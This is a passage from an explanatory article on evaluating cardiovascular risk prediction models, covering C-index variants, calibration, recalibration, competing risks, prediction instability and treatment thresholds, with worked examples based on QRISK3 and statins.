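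Antolini, Boracchi and Biganzoli (2005), in *A time dependent discrimination index for survival data*, proposed a version for this situation. For each comparable pair, it compares the two predicted chances of surviving past the time of the earlier event, here 94% and 99%, and counts the pair as correct if the person who had that event had the lower chance. When the predicted survival curves never cross, the result is the same as Harrell's. This version is popular for neural networks that predict a whole survival curve. It can't be applied to a points score, which doesn't predict a curve.

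### One dataset, several C-indices

Researchers rarely program these formulas themselves. In *The C-Index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) compared R and Python packages and found that functions that seem to do the same job can return different values. The pysurvival package reports whichever is larger, C or 1 − C, so a model that ranks patients worse than chance, with a C-index of 0.40, comes out as 0.60. The pycox package calculates Antolini's original index only if the user requests it by name. The widely used survival package in R can apply weights for censoring but doesn't by default.

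Ties were one of the main sources of variation. Sierra and colleagues fitted a model with age as its only predictor and rounded ages in the test data to five-year bands, so that many patients had equal risks. Including the ties raised the C-index in pycox and pysurvival and slightly lowered it in two other packages. In their original data, which had almost no ties, the rule for handling them made no practical difference. The same is usually true when comparing two machine-learning models with finely graded risks. A points score gives many patients the same value, so the rule can affect a comparison with one.

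The type of C-index mattered much more. The researchers tested five models on 1,937 breast cancer patients, 1,125 of whom had died. The table gives some of their results, calculated first with a package that, like Uno's method, uses censoring weights and a ten-year cut-off, and then with Antolini's index.

| Model | Weighted C-index, ten-year cut-off | Antolini's index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.635 | 0.632 |
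| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| Cox-Time (neural network) | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit is the worst model in one column and the best in the other. Sierra and colleagues think this is because its training procedure rewards the kind of ordering that Antolini's index measures. Most of the other differences in the table are smaller than the margins of error of about ±0.025. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which fifth of the patients the researchers held back for testing, but papers that introduce a new model often report results from a single split.

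Because there are several C-indices, researchers can easily choose one that favours a particular model. In *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2022) call such unfair comparisons C-hacking, whether or not they are intentional. One form is to calculate several indices and report only the most flattering. Another is to use different indices for different models and call them all "the C-index". The form most likely to happen by accident is to reduce each survival curve a model predicts to a single risk without explaining how.

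They used a standard dataset of 300 laboratory rats to show how easily the method of calculating the C-index can change which model scores higher. By Antolini's index, a Cox regression scored higher than a random survival forest, 0.852 to 0.757. When they summed each rat's predicted risk over the whole study and used Harrell's index, the forest scored higher, 0.878 to 0.859. When they ranked the rats by predicted survival at the single time that most favored the forest, its score rose to 0.897. When they averaged the survival curves without correcting for the curves ending before all the rats had died, the forest scored 0.104, which is so low that it could only come from a mistake in the method.

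To prevent this kind of selective reporting, researchers should choose the index, the tie rule and the cut-off time before they see any results, then run both tools through the same function. If one of the tools is a points score, they should use Harrell's or Uno's index with half credit for ties, or the AUROC at the prediction horizon. Sierra and colleagues also warn that when a review pools published C-indices, part of the variation between studies may come from the software.

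### Why the patients' ages matter so much

A wide age range raises the C-index. Suppose a study includes 1,000 people aged 45, of whom 20 have an event within ten years, and 1,000 people aged 75, of whom 200 do. A model that predicts risk from age alone gives everyone of the same age the same prediction, so its C-index within each age group is 0.5. In the two groups combined, its C-index is 0.73, because most of the events occur in the older group.

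Together, the two groups have 220 people with an event and 1,780 without, which makes 391,600 pairs. The model ranks 196,000 of these pairs correctly, because the person with the event is 75 and the other is 45. It ranks 16,000 incorrectly, because the 45-year-old had the event. The remaining 179,600 are ties between people of the same age and count half. The AUROC is (196,000 + 89,800)/391,600, or 0.73, even though the model can't tell any two people of the same age apart.

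A wide age range can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a new blood test raises the share of correctly ordered same-age pairs from 50% to 60% and doesn't change the order of the other pairs. The AUROC rises by 0.10 within each age group, but only from 0.73 to about 0.78 in the combined group, because fewer than half of the pairs there are the same age. The gain in AUROC from the same test therefore looks about twice as large in a study of 75-year-olds as in a study of all adults.

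For that reason, a C-index is more informative when reported with the age range or separately for each age band. White and Rapsomaniki, in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, use a more formal method that adjusts the measure for predictors whose distribution the study controls.

In the age example, if nothing else distinguished the people within each age group, their true risks would be 2% and 20%, and no model could achieve a C-index above 0.73. A model could reach 1 only if it were possible to know in advance exactly who will have an event and when. In practice the maximum is lower, and nobody knows what it is for a given group of patients.

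### What a gain of 0.01 to 0.05 means

A gain of 0.01 in the AUROC means that the model orders one more pair in every hundred correctly. Among 1,000 people with 80 events, that is 736 of the 73,600 pairs. Each person with an event belongs to 920 pairs, so a small change in the ranking can produce this gain. It would be enough for each of the 80 people with an event to move up past about nine more of the 920 without one. Two of the 80 moving from the middle of the ranking to the top would also be enough. A gain of 0.05 is equivalent to each person with an event moving up past about 46 people without one.

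Whether a change in predicted risk affects treatment depends on where it happens. A person who goes from 22% to 30% passes many others in the ranking but would have been offered a statin anyway. Someone who goes from 9% to 11% may pass fewer people but crosses England's threshold for offering a statin. The C-index reflects only the number of people passed in each case.

A small gain in the C-index can also understate the value of a new predictor. Hartman and Richards point out that comparisons between patients with very similar risks often dominate the C-index. Under the assumptions of a Cox regression, where one patient's event rate is a constant multiple of another's, even a perfect model would correctly order a patient at 5% risk and a patient at 5.5% only about 52 times in 100. No new test can much improve the ordering of such pairs, and most populations contain a great many of them.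 Hartman and Richards suggest estimating how the chance of a correct order rises with the gap between two predicted risks, which shows where a model separates patients well. In their simulations, this measure responded much more strongly than the C-index when a useful predictor was added. A gain of 0.01 is therefore not enough to decide whether a model is worth adopting.

Before anyone interprets a small gain, though, they need to know that it is real. Both tools predict for the same people, so a sample that happens to contain many easy cases raises both C-indices together. What matters is the uncertainty in the difference, which is

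SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two C-indices and *r* is the correlation between them. Say both standard errors are 0.010, the correlation is 0.9 and the gain is 0.015. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0045, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.006 to 0.024. If a researcher ignores the correlation, the interval runs from −0.013 to 0.043 and the gain seems to be noise. People who compare two separate confidence intervals and see that they overlap are making much the same mistake.

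Therneau and Watson (2017) derived a formula for the variance of the difference between two C-indices. A simpler method is to draw a new sample of patients from the study at random, allowing repeats, then recalculate both C-indices and record the difference. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. This interval accounts only for chance in which patients were in the study, so a gain with a narrow interval can still shrink at another hospital.

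Even a large and certain gain in C-index doesn't show that a model is worth using. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), guidance from an international group of statisticians, states that no AUROC marks a model as useful. The measure doesn't account for what doctors will do with the prediction or how bad each kind of error is. The age-only model has a respectable C-index of 0.73, but it would put every 75-year-old above the 10% threshold and every 45-year-old below it, which a GP could do without a model. A model with a C-index of 0.65 among people whose risks are close to the threshold might improve more decisions. TRisk, a neural network for predicting cardiovascular disease, has a C-index of 0.910, but that figure doesn't show how many events it misses at a threshold of 10%.

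### Proper measures and the fixed horizon

A measure of prediction is proper if no model can be expected to score better than one that gives every patient their true risk. If a measure is not proper, researchers who pick the model with the best score may pick a wrong model over a correct one.

Van Calster and colleagues call the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome semi-proper because the true risks always reach the highest value, but other predictions can equal it, including badly wrong ones that leave the patients in the same order. When the purpose is to predict risk by a fixed time, such as ten years, a wrong model can have a higher C-index than the correct one. *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) proves this with an example in which every patient has the same 63% chance of an event by the fixed time, and a marker affects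 only whether events tend to come early or late. The correct model gives everyone 63%, so every pair is a tie and the C-index is 0.5. A wrong model that ranks patients by the marker reaches 0.619.

This happens because the C-index depends on the order in which events happen, while a ten-year risk is only about whether an event happens within ten years. A model's C-index improves if it gives a higher risk to a patient who has a heart attack in year 2 than to one who has a heart attack in year 8, although both should have had a high ten-year risk. Cutting off follow-up at the prediction horizon doesn't solve this. In the same example, it raised the wrong model's C-index to 0.679.

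Blanche and colleagues instead recommend the AUROC at the horizon, which compares people who had an event by year 10 only with people who went all ten years without one. Among the five invented patients, A, B and D are each compared with E, and C is excluded because C left too early to classify. Both the model and the points score order all three pairs correctly, so their different rankings of B against C and D no longer affect the result.

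The C-index is safe when the patient with the higher risk has the higher event rate at every moment, as in a standard Cox regression, because the true ten-year risks then reach the highest C-index. But Blanche and colleagues note that effects that change over time are common when follow-up is long, and that tests for them often have little power. Cardiology probably has many such effects, since the danger from a heart attack or an operation is concentrated in the first weeks.

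How much this matters depends on how common events are. With complete follow-up, the C-index and the ten-year AUROC differ only because the C-index also counts pairs in which both people had an event. With 80 events among 1,000 people, there are 3,160 such pairs, or 4% of all comparable pairs. If a model has an AUROC of 0.75 and orders those pairs correctly only 55% of the time, its C-index is 0.742. In patients with existing heart disease, where 400 of 1,000 might have an event over several years, these pairs make up a quarter of the total and the two measures can differ more. For a QRISK3-like score, the objection is right in principle but the effect is usually small, though a difference of 0.008 is nearly as large as a gain of 0.01.

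The gaps can be much larger in real data. Blanche and colleagues fitted one regression to a well-known dataset on liver disease and evaluated its five-year predictions in five ways, with results from 0.771 to 0.892. Part of that spread came from differences in how many years of follow-up each version included. Antolini's index has a similar problem. Sierra and colleagues report that a wrong set of survival curves can score higher on it than the true set.

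### Rare events and precision-recall curves

Many machine-learning researchers have a different objection to the AUROC, that it makes models look too good when events are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will have an event. At some threshold, a model finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. This looks excellent on the ROC curve, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 80 of the 575 flagged patients (14%) will have an event.

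The proposed alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. The area under it, the AUPRC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The survey *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) repeats the common advice that the AUPRC is especially informative for rare events because it leaves out true negatives.

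Van Calster and colleagues reject this advice. They argue that the AUROC isn't misleading, since it was only meant to measure how well a model separates people with and without an event. They also argue that true negatives matter in medicine. A patient who is correctly spared a catheter procedure or a lifelong tablet benefits.

The AUPRC also changes with how common the event is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had an event, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give 1,600 true positives, 400 false positives and a precision of 80% instead of 14%, although the model would be no better at telling patients apart. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the event rate, so an AUPRC from a hospital ward can't be compared with one from a GP's surgery.

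Two models tested on the same patients face the same event rate, as the AUPRC's defenders can point out, and the choice of measure then often makes no difference. According to *Resolving power* (2023), the AUPRC and the C-index always agree on which model is better if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout. They can disagree only when the curves cross, and then the AUPRC favors the model that does better among the patients with the highest predicted risks. That may be the part of the ranking that matters to a clinic with room for only a few patients, but the AUPRC is estimated imprecisely when a study has few events, which is when people recommend it.

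In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyzed mathematically how the AUROC and AUPRC respond when a model corrects its mistakes. They concluded that the AUPRC is not generally better for rare events. They also found that its emphasis on the top of the list can unduly favor improvements in groups where events are more common. In cardiology, that could mean choosing a model that improves predictions for older men over one that improves them for younger women, whose heart attacks are rarer and easier to overlook.

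Critics of the AUPRC have the stronger argument, but people who worry about rare events are right that a model with an AUROC of 0.90 can still produce a very large number of false alarms. Papers should show this directly by reporting how many people the model flags at the threshold doctors will use, and how many of those go on to have an event. The AUPRC is less direct because it averages precision over every possible threshold, including many that no doctor would choose.

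### What the C-index is still good for

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fit the paper's own aim or relied on assumptions about censoring that the paper hadn't stated, justified or corrected for. The share was 73% for papers about methods and 68% for applied ones. The 72% includes papers that only partly met these criteria, so it doesn't mean that 72% reached wrong conclusions. In a typical mismatch, one team set out to predict how long patients with leukemia would survive but tested only whether the model ranked them correctly.

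According to the paper, good ranking guarantees neither accurate risks nor accurate survival times, and models trained purely to rank have done poorly on both when researchers retested them. Some defend using the C-index alone because models that score better on it usually do better on other measures too. That doesn't excuse leaving out a second kind of measure, since reporting one would show whether a model has these problems.

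The C-index suits decisions that depend only on how patients rank by risk. Lillelund and colleagues give the example of prioritizing patients for a scarce medical resource. If a hospital has 50 places a month in a cardiac rehabilitation program and wants to give them to the patients at highest risk, each patient's exact risk doesn't matter.

The C-index is also a good early filter when comparing a new model with a guideline score, because recalibration can correct a model's risks but seldom improves its ranking. If a model ranks the same patients no better than QRISK3, and the paired difference in C-index has a narrow confidence interval around zero, the model needs some other advantage, such as requiring fewer measurements.

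## Whether the predicted risks are correct

If a programming error divided every risk that QRISK3 predicts by 100, its C-index would not change, because everyone would keep their place in the ranking. But a person with a 40% risk would get a prediction of 0.4%, and a GP following the 10% rule would not offer anyone a statin. Van Calster and colleagues use the same example for an ovarian cancer model, where the error would steer even women at extremely high risk away from the more extensive operation.

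If a model doubles every true risk, a GP who offers statins at a predicted risk of 10% will offer them from a true risk of 5%, where about twice as many people have to take the drug for one to benefit as at 10%. If a model halves every risk, people aren't offered statins until their true risk reaches 20%.

Risk scores can rank people almost equally well and still predict very different numbers of events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, tested three scores in 79,497 Chinese adults without cardiovascular disease, most of whom they followed for ten years. Among men, the C-index was 0.675 for the American Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.685 for both PREVENT and China-PAR, a score developed in China. But the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted about 50% more events than occurred, China-PAR about 20% more, and PREVENT nearly 25%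 fewer.

### Comparing predictions with events

The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of events is the sum of all the patients' predicted risks. If 1,000 patients have a mean predicted risk of 15%, the expected number is 150. If 100 events occur, the ratio is 100/150, or 0.67. The model overestimates risk if the ratio is below 1 and underestimates it if the ratio is above 1.

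The same gap gives a different percentage depending on whether it is divided by predicted or observed events. In this example, there were 33% fewer events than predicted, which means the predictions were 50% too high. Li, Chen and colleagues describe the Pooled Cohort Equations as overestimating men's risk by 34.9%, because the ratio of observed to predicted events was 0.651. As a percentage of observed events, the overestimate was 54%.

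Researchers can also fit a small regression to the predictions:

logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. To find the calibration intercept, they fix *b* at 1 and estimate *a*. If every patient had a predicted risk of 15% and 10% had an event, *a* would be ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.15/0.85), or −0.46. A negative intercept, like a ratio below 1, means overestimation.

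To find the calibration slope, they estimate *b* as well. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.65 and its predictions are correct for patients with a predicted risk of 10%. Patients with a predicted risk of 40% then have a true risk of about 26%, and patients with a predicted risk of 2% have a true risk of about 3.6%. Flexible models that have learned chance patterns in their training data often have slopes below 1. In the Chinese men, a version of this regression for survival data gave a slope of 0.653 for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

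A calibration plot shows where predicted risks are too high or too low. Researchers usually sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and plot each group's event rate against its mean predicted risk. If the predictions are correct, the points lie on the diagonal. Researchers can also draw a smooth curve, which avoids grouping people with different risks. For the Pooled Cohort Equations in Chinese men, the average distance between the curve and the diagonal was 3.6 percentage points, and for one man in ten it was more than 10 points. The plot also shows whether the errors fall near the treatment threshold, where they can change a decision.

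Many older papers report only the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks whether the differences between predicted and observed rates could be due to chance. Van Calster and colleagues consider it outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass the test in a small study, and a model with only trivial errors can fail it in a very large one. The result also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

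### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio or intercept |
| Weak | The predictions are also neither too spread out nor too close together | Slope |
| Moderate | Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and so on for every other predicted risk | Calibration plot |
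| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of the model's inputs | No complete check; separate plots for subgroups help |

A model can have a perfect calibration plot even if every patient's predicted risk is wrong. For example, a model that includes smoking might give a group of patients a risk of 20%, when the two thirds who don't smoke have a true risk of 15% and the third who smoke have a true risk of 30%. The group's average risk is still 20%, as predicted. Strong calibration, which requires correct risks for every combination of inputs, would rule this out. It is practically unattainable, because a score with twenty inputs has far more combinations than any study has patients. Researchers can at least plot calibration separately by age, sex, ethnic group and existing illness, since an average can hide errors such as CaRi-Heart's overestimation of risk in people with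 obstructive disease.

### Event rates that fall over the years

Cardiovascular disease became less common in England during the period that supplied QRISK3's data, 1998 to 2015. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, measured how this decline affects a risk score's predictions. They fitted a regression with QRISK3's inputs to about three million patients who entered the records before 2010, then used it to predict five-year risks for about 800,000 who entered later. The predictions were substantially too high.

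When Pate and colleagues added each patient's date of entry as an input, mean predicted risk in the later group fell from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men, and calibration improved a lot. The predictions still fell by about a third after an adjustment for statins started during follow-up, so the growing use of statins does not seem to fully explain the trend. Pate and colleagues want other researchers to repeat the analysis in different data before anyone changes a score, partly because changes in how doctors record disease could have contributed to the trend.

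QRISK's developers refit the scores on newer data each year, which helps, but a score fitted to many years of data still reflects event rates from the whole period. A machine-learning model trained on the last few years of records can look better calibrated than an older score simply because its data are newer.

### Statins started during follow-up

A GP deciding whether to offer a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) used patients who weren't taking statins at the start, but in any such study some people start one during follow-up and so have fewer events. Suppose 100 people each have an untreated risk of 20%, and 30 of them immediately start a statin that cuts their risk by a quarter. The group will have about 18.5 events, and a model trained on it will predict a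 risk of 18.5%.

*Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) corrected for later statin use in the records of 1.68 million people, about 238,000 of whom started statins. The model used the 25% reduction in risk found in clinical trials. The correction raised the mean predicted ten-year risk of 65-year-old men from 17.3% to 18.5%, and that of women the same age from 9.9% to 10.4%. It moved few people across the 10% threshold. Ignoring later statin use makes predictions too low, which partly offsets the effect of falling event rates.

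Treatment can also make a correct model look wrong in a validation. If GPs give statins to most people with a predicted risk above 10%, fewer of those people will have events than the model predicted, and the calibration plot will show an overestimate in that range. Xu and colleagues accounted for this by estimating how long treated patients would have gone without an event if they had not taken a statin.

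### Deaths from other causes

Standard survival methods treat a patient who dies of cancer like one who moves away. They assume the patient would have had heart attacks at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose that out of 1,000 people aged 80, 100 have a cardiovascular event in the first five years and 300 die of something else. Of the remaining 600, 60 have an event in the next five years. The ten-year risk is therefore 160 in 1,000, or 16%. Treating the deaths as censoring gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. da Silva and Alvares (2026) note in *The C-index illusion* that the error is always an overestimate. It grows with the number of deaths from other causes, so it matters most for older and sicker patients.

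*Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (2022) describes a score that treats death from other causes as a separate outcome. CRISK uses the same inputs as QRISK3, and a second version, CRISK-CCI, adds a measure of the patient's other serious illnesses. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues developed both on 1.9 million British patients and tested them on nearly a million more. For women, all three scores had a C-index of 0.863 or 0.864. For men, it was 0.832 for QRISK3, 0.833 for CRISK and 0.819 for CRISK-CCI.

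QRISK3 overestimated risk in older people and in those with several illnesses. CRISK did so less, and CRISK-CCI had the best calibration overall. In men, CRISK-CCI had the most accurate risks but the lowest C-index, so anyone comparing the scores by C-index alone would have rejected it. CRISK-CCI moved 21% to 69% of women and 27% to 57% of men to a lower risk category, depending on the category QRISK3 had put them in. Both CRISK versions had some advantage because the test patients came from the database used to build them, while QRISK3 was built from a different one.

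A predictor that treats deaths as censoring overestimates risk. A validation that does the same can hide this error, because the observed rate is then too high as well. Li, Chen and colleagues calculated their observed rates this way, but the effect was probably small because the participants' mean age was 55.

### The study of 19 methods

Mishandling patients who leave follow-up can cause much larger errors. Many machine-learning methods predict a yes-or-no outcome, and researchers who use them often count anyone without a recorded event as healthy, however briefly they followed that person. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) showed how this affects ten-year predictions.

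One study used the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 English general practices. Only about 450,000 of them either had an event within ten years or stayed registered for all ten. The researchers compared 19 methods, 12 of them from machine learning, and gave nearly all the methods the same inputs as QRISK3. Every method had a C-index of about 0.87 and a Brier score of about 0.03. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). A low score is weak evidence of good calibration when events are rare. If 3% of patients have an event, a model that gives everyone a risk of 3% has a Brier score of 0.029.

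The methods predicted very different risks for the same patients. The table shows what four of them predicted for patients whose QRISK3 risk was 9.5% to 10.5%.

| Method (software package) | Predicted ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Caret) | 2.2% to 5.8% |
| Neural network (Caret) | 2.4% to 7.2% |
| Random forest (Caret) | 2.9% to 9.2% |
| Random forest (Sklearn) | 3.1% to 9.3% |

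QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above 7.5%, a treatment threshold in American guidelines at the time. Another model would have put 57.8% of them below it.

Much of the disagreement between these models arises because some methods ignore censoring, which makes their predicted risks too low. Every range in the table lies below 9.5%, so these methods gave lower risks to practically everyone, and the study's calibration plots showed that methods ignoring censoring did underestimate risk. The models therefore weren't equally good, though they had similar C-indexes and people often cite these figures as proof that equally good models disagree about patients. Censoring doesn't explain all the disagreement, because when the researchers removed the censored patients, the predicted risks changed in size but still varied as much between methods.

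Li, Sperrin and colleagues left out random survival forests, which do account for censoring, because the software couldn't handle so many records. Liu and colleagues have since tested survival machine-learning models on English GP data.

### The same patient under different models

Models that handle censoring properly can also give the same person different risks. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues started with a regression like QRISK's and added adjustments, including one for the yearly fall in event rates and one for differences between regions. Women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first version mostly had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last. Harrell's C-index stayed between 0.86 and 0.87.

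A patient's predicted risk depends partly on which patients happened to supply the data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data from the GUSTO-I trial to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They refitted the same regression hundreds of times on random resamples of the original patients. With 40,830 patients, a person whose original prediction was 20% got predictions of about 15% to 25% from the refitted models. With only 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. Yet the small model had a C-index of 0.82, slightly higher than the large model's 0.80. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, add that such instability eventually shows up as poor calibration in new patients.

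Neural networks have a further source of variation because their training starts from random numbers. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained networks and regressions 100 times each. In simulated data, when they drew a new sample of 500 training patients each time, predictions for a typical patient with a true risk of 40% to 50% ranged over 26 percentage points for a regression and 49 for a two-layer network. When they changed only the random starting point, the network's predictions still ranged over 14 points, while those of a regression fitted in the standard way did not change. In the GUSTO-I data, the networks were also less stable than the regressions, but mostly for patients far above the 7% threshold, who would have been classed as high-risk anyway.

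More training data reduces the variation in a patient's predicted risk that comes from sampling, but not the variation from researchers' choices. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer, varying the algorithm, the definitions of the inputs and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients, models built with the same choices gave a patient predictions that spanned 4 percentage points on average. Across all combinations of choices, the average span was 39 points. The spans would be narrower for ten-year risk of heart disease, which is less common than cancer was in these patients (37%).

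Barreñada and colleagues argue that doctors can still use models with unstable predictions, because a decision rule that helps patients on average is worth having even if another equally helpful model would have treated different people. Riley and colleagues accept that a 10% statin rule can reduce heart disease in the population despite this instability, but they point out that most consultations are about one patient. Both arguments seem right, and together they suggest that a GP should treat a score of 11% as a reason to talk about statins, not as a precise fact about the person.

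Disagreement between a model and a guideline score doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Researchers can learn more by looking at the patients whom the two place on opposite sides of the threshold. If 6% of the patients whom only the score places above a 10% risk go on to have an event, the score overestimated their risk.

### How recalibration works

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's risks to a new population and keeps the relative weights of its inputs. van Smeden and colleagues say it may be necessary whenever the event rate in the development data differs from the rate where doctors will use the model. For a survival score of the form 1 − S₀(*t*)^exp(weighted sum), Li, Chen and colleagues used the following steps, separately for men and women:

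1. They set aside 40% of the patients for testing and used the other 60% for recalibration.
2. They calculated each patient's weighted sum with the published weights, but measured each risk factor from the local average instead of the original one.
3. They replaced S₀, the share of average patients without an event at ten years, with the local figure.
4. In a second version, they also estimated the calibration slope, multiplied every weighted sum by it and re-estimated S₀.
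5. They checked the calibration of the new versions in the patients they had set aside.

In the earlier example, a patient with a weighted sum of 0.8 and an S₀ of 0.95 had a risk of 10.8%. If the local S₀ is 0.97 and the local averages are the same as the original ones, the risk falls to 6.6%. If the slope is 0.7 and the new S₀ is again 0.97, the weighted sum becomes 0.56 and the risk falls to 5.2%.

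For a machine-learning model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, researchers similarly take the logit of each prediction, multiply it by the slope and add the intercept. In the example with a predicted risk of 15% and an observed rate of 10%, the intercept of −0.46 changes a prediction of 12% to 7.9%. If all patients get the same correction and the slope is positive, their ranking by risk does not change.

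The correction has to come from the population in which the score will be used. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, women had about half as many events as China-PAR predicted, but the paper cites another recent Chinese study in which the score underestimated women's risk by 40%. A single correction for the whole country would have made the score worse in one of the two groups.

### Whether to recalibrate before a comparison

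A new model trained on local patients reflects the local event rate, while a published score reflects the event rate of the population used to develop it. If the score's predictions are twice the true risks, it will flag far more people at a 10% threshold than the model does, and the model will look better at choosing whom to treat. Some or all of that advantage may disappear once researchers correct the score's baseline survival, S₀. Miscalibration also lowers net benefit, so it can determine which tool does better on that measure too. The fairest test of what machine learning contributes is therefore to recalibrate both tools on the same patients and compare them on others. The machine-learning model also needs recalibrating when researchers use it at a new hospital, where its predicted risks can be as wrong as the score's.

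The objection to comparing a new model with a recalibrated score is that no doctor uses that score. A GP's software calculates the published QRISK3, so a practice deciding whether to replace it needs to know whether the new model does better than the published version. Recalibrating also requires local records of who had events, which a clinic may not have.

Recalibration can make a score worse for the people it was meant for. UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so a version of QRISK3 recalibrated to them would give ordinary GP patients risks that are too low. Recalibrating to patients who already take statins has a similar effect, because it lowers the predicted risk of people who don't take them.

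Researchers can answer most of this by reporting how the new model compares with both the published score and a recalibrated version of it. The first comparison shows whether patients would be better off if doctors switched today. The second shows how much of that improvement requires a new model. If the recalibrated score performs as well as the new model, correcting the score is the easier remedy, and in England the yearly QRISK update would be an obvious way to do it.

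## Sensitivity, missed events and the choice of threshold

Even with accurate risk estimates, doctors have to decide how high a risk must be before they offer treatment. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the people who will have an event but also means treating more people who won't. Rao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, applied QRISK3 to the records of 747,076 adults in England and scaled the results to 1,000 people, 45 of whom had a cardiovascular event on record. At a 10% threshold, QRISK3 flagged 272 people and missed 9 events. At 15% it flagged 187 and missed 15, and at 20% it flagged 131 and missed 21. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed event is compared with an unnecessary treatment, so statistics alone can't settle the choice.

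### Setting the threshold by its consequences

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. For a patient with risk *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average if

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H

which makes the threshold H/(H + B). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10. A doctor who uses 10% therefore accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each person who needed one. At 5% the figure is 19, and at 20% it is four.

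For a statin, H includes the daily tablet and the small chance of muscle pain. B is smaller than the value of preventing a heart attack, since the drug prevents only some of them. According to *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*, the 10% threshold followed health-economic modelling. But patients can reasonably disagree with it. Someone who hates taking tablets might wait until 20%, and someone whose father died of a heart attack at 50 might start at 5%. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing between a smaller and a larger operation for an ovarian tumor. A study should therefore test a model across the range of thresholds that doctors and patients might choose.

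### What is wrong with the Youden index

Many papers pick the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Van Calster and colleagues object that this method treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine, and that it implicitly sets the threshold at the event rate.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 people will have an event. If a doctor lowers the threshold to include 100 more people with a risk of 5%, the model detects another 5 of the 300 events, so sensitivity rises by 1.7 percentage points. It also flags another 95 of the 9,700 people without an event, so specificity falls by 1.0 point. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, therefore rises. If the 100 people have a risk of 2%, sensitivity rises by only 0.7 points while specificity still falls by 1.0, so the index falls. The two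 changes balance at a risk of 3%, which is the event rate.

In this population, choosing the threshold by the Youden index means treating patients with a risk of 3% or more. In a heart clinic where 40% of patients have an event, it means treating only those with a risk of 40% or more. A patient with a 10% risk would get the drug in the first setting but not the second, though it would help them equally in both. In a study of emergency patients with chest pain, where 13% were having a heart attack, a threshold chosen this way would allow a patient with a 10% chance of one to be sent home.

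The index also distorts comparisons. If researchers use it to choose the best threshold for each tool separately, the two tools end up with different thresholds, and the paper doesn't show what would happen under any one treatment rule. If they choose the thresholds on the same patients they use to report the results, both tools look better than they are.

### Why the miss rate can rise while the event rate falls

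In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 people will have an event, and doctors treat from a predicted risk of 10%.

| | Guideline score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Events among them | 800 | 780 |
| People flagged who have no event | 3,200 | 2,220 |
| People below the threshold | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Events among them (missed) | 200 | 220 |
| Miss rate | 200/1,000 = 20% | 220/1,000 = 22% |
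| Event rate below the threshold | 200/6,000 = 3.3% | 220/7,000 = 3.1% |

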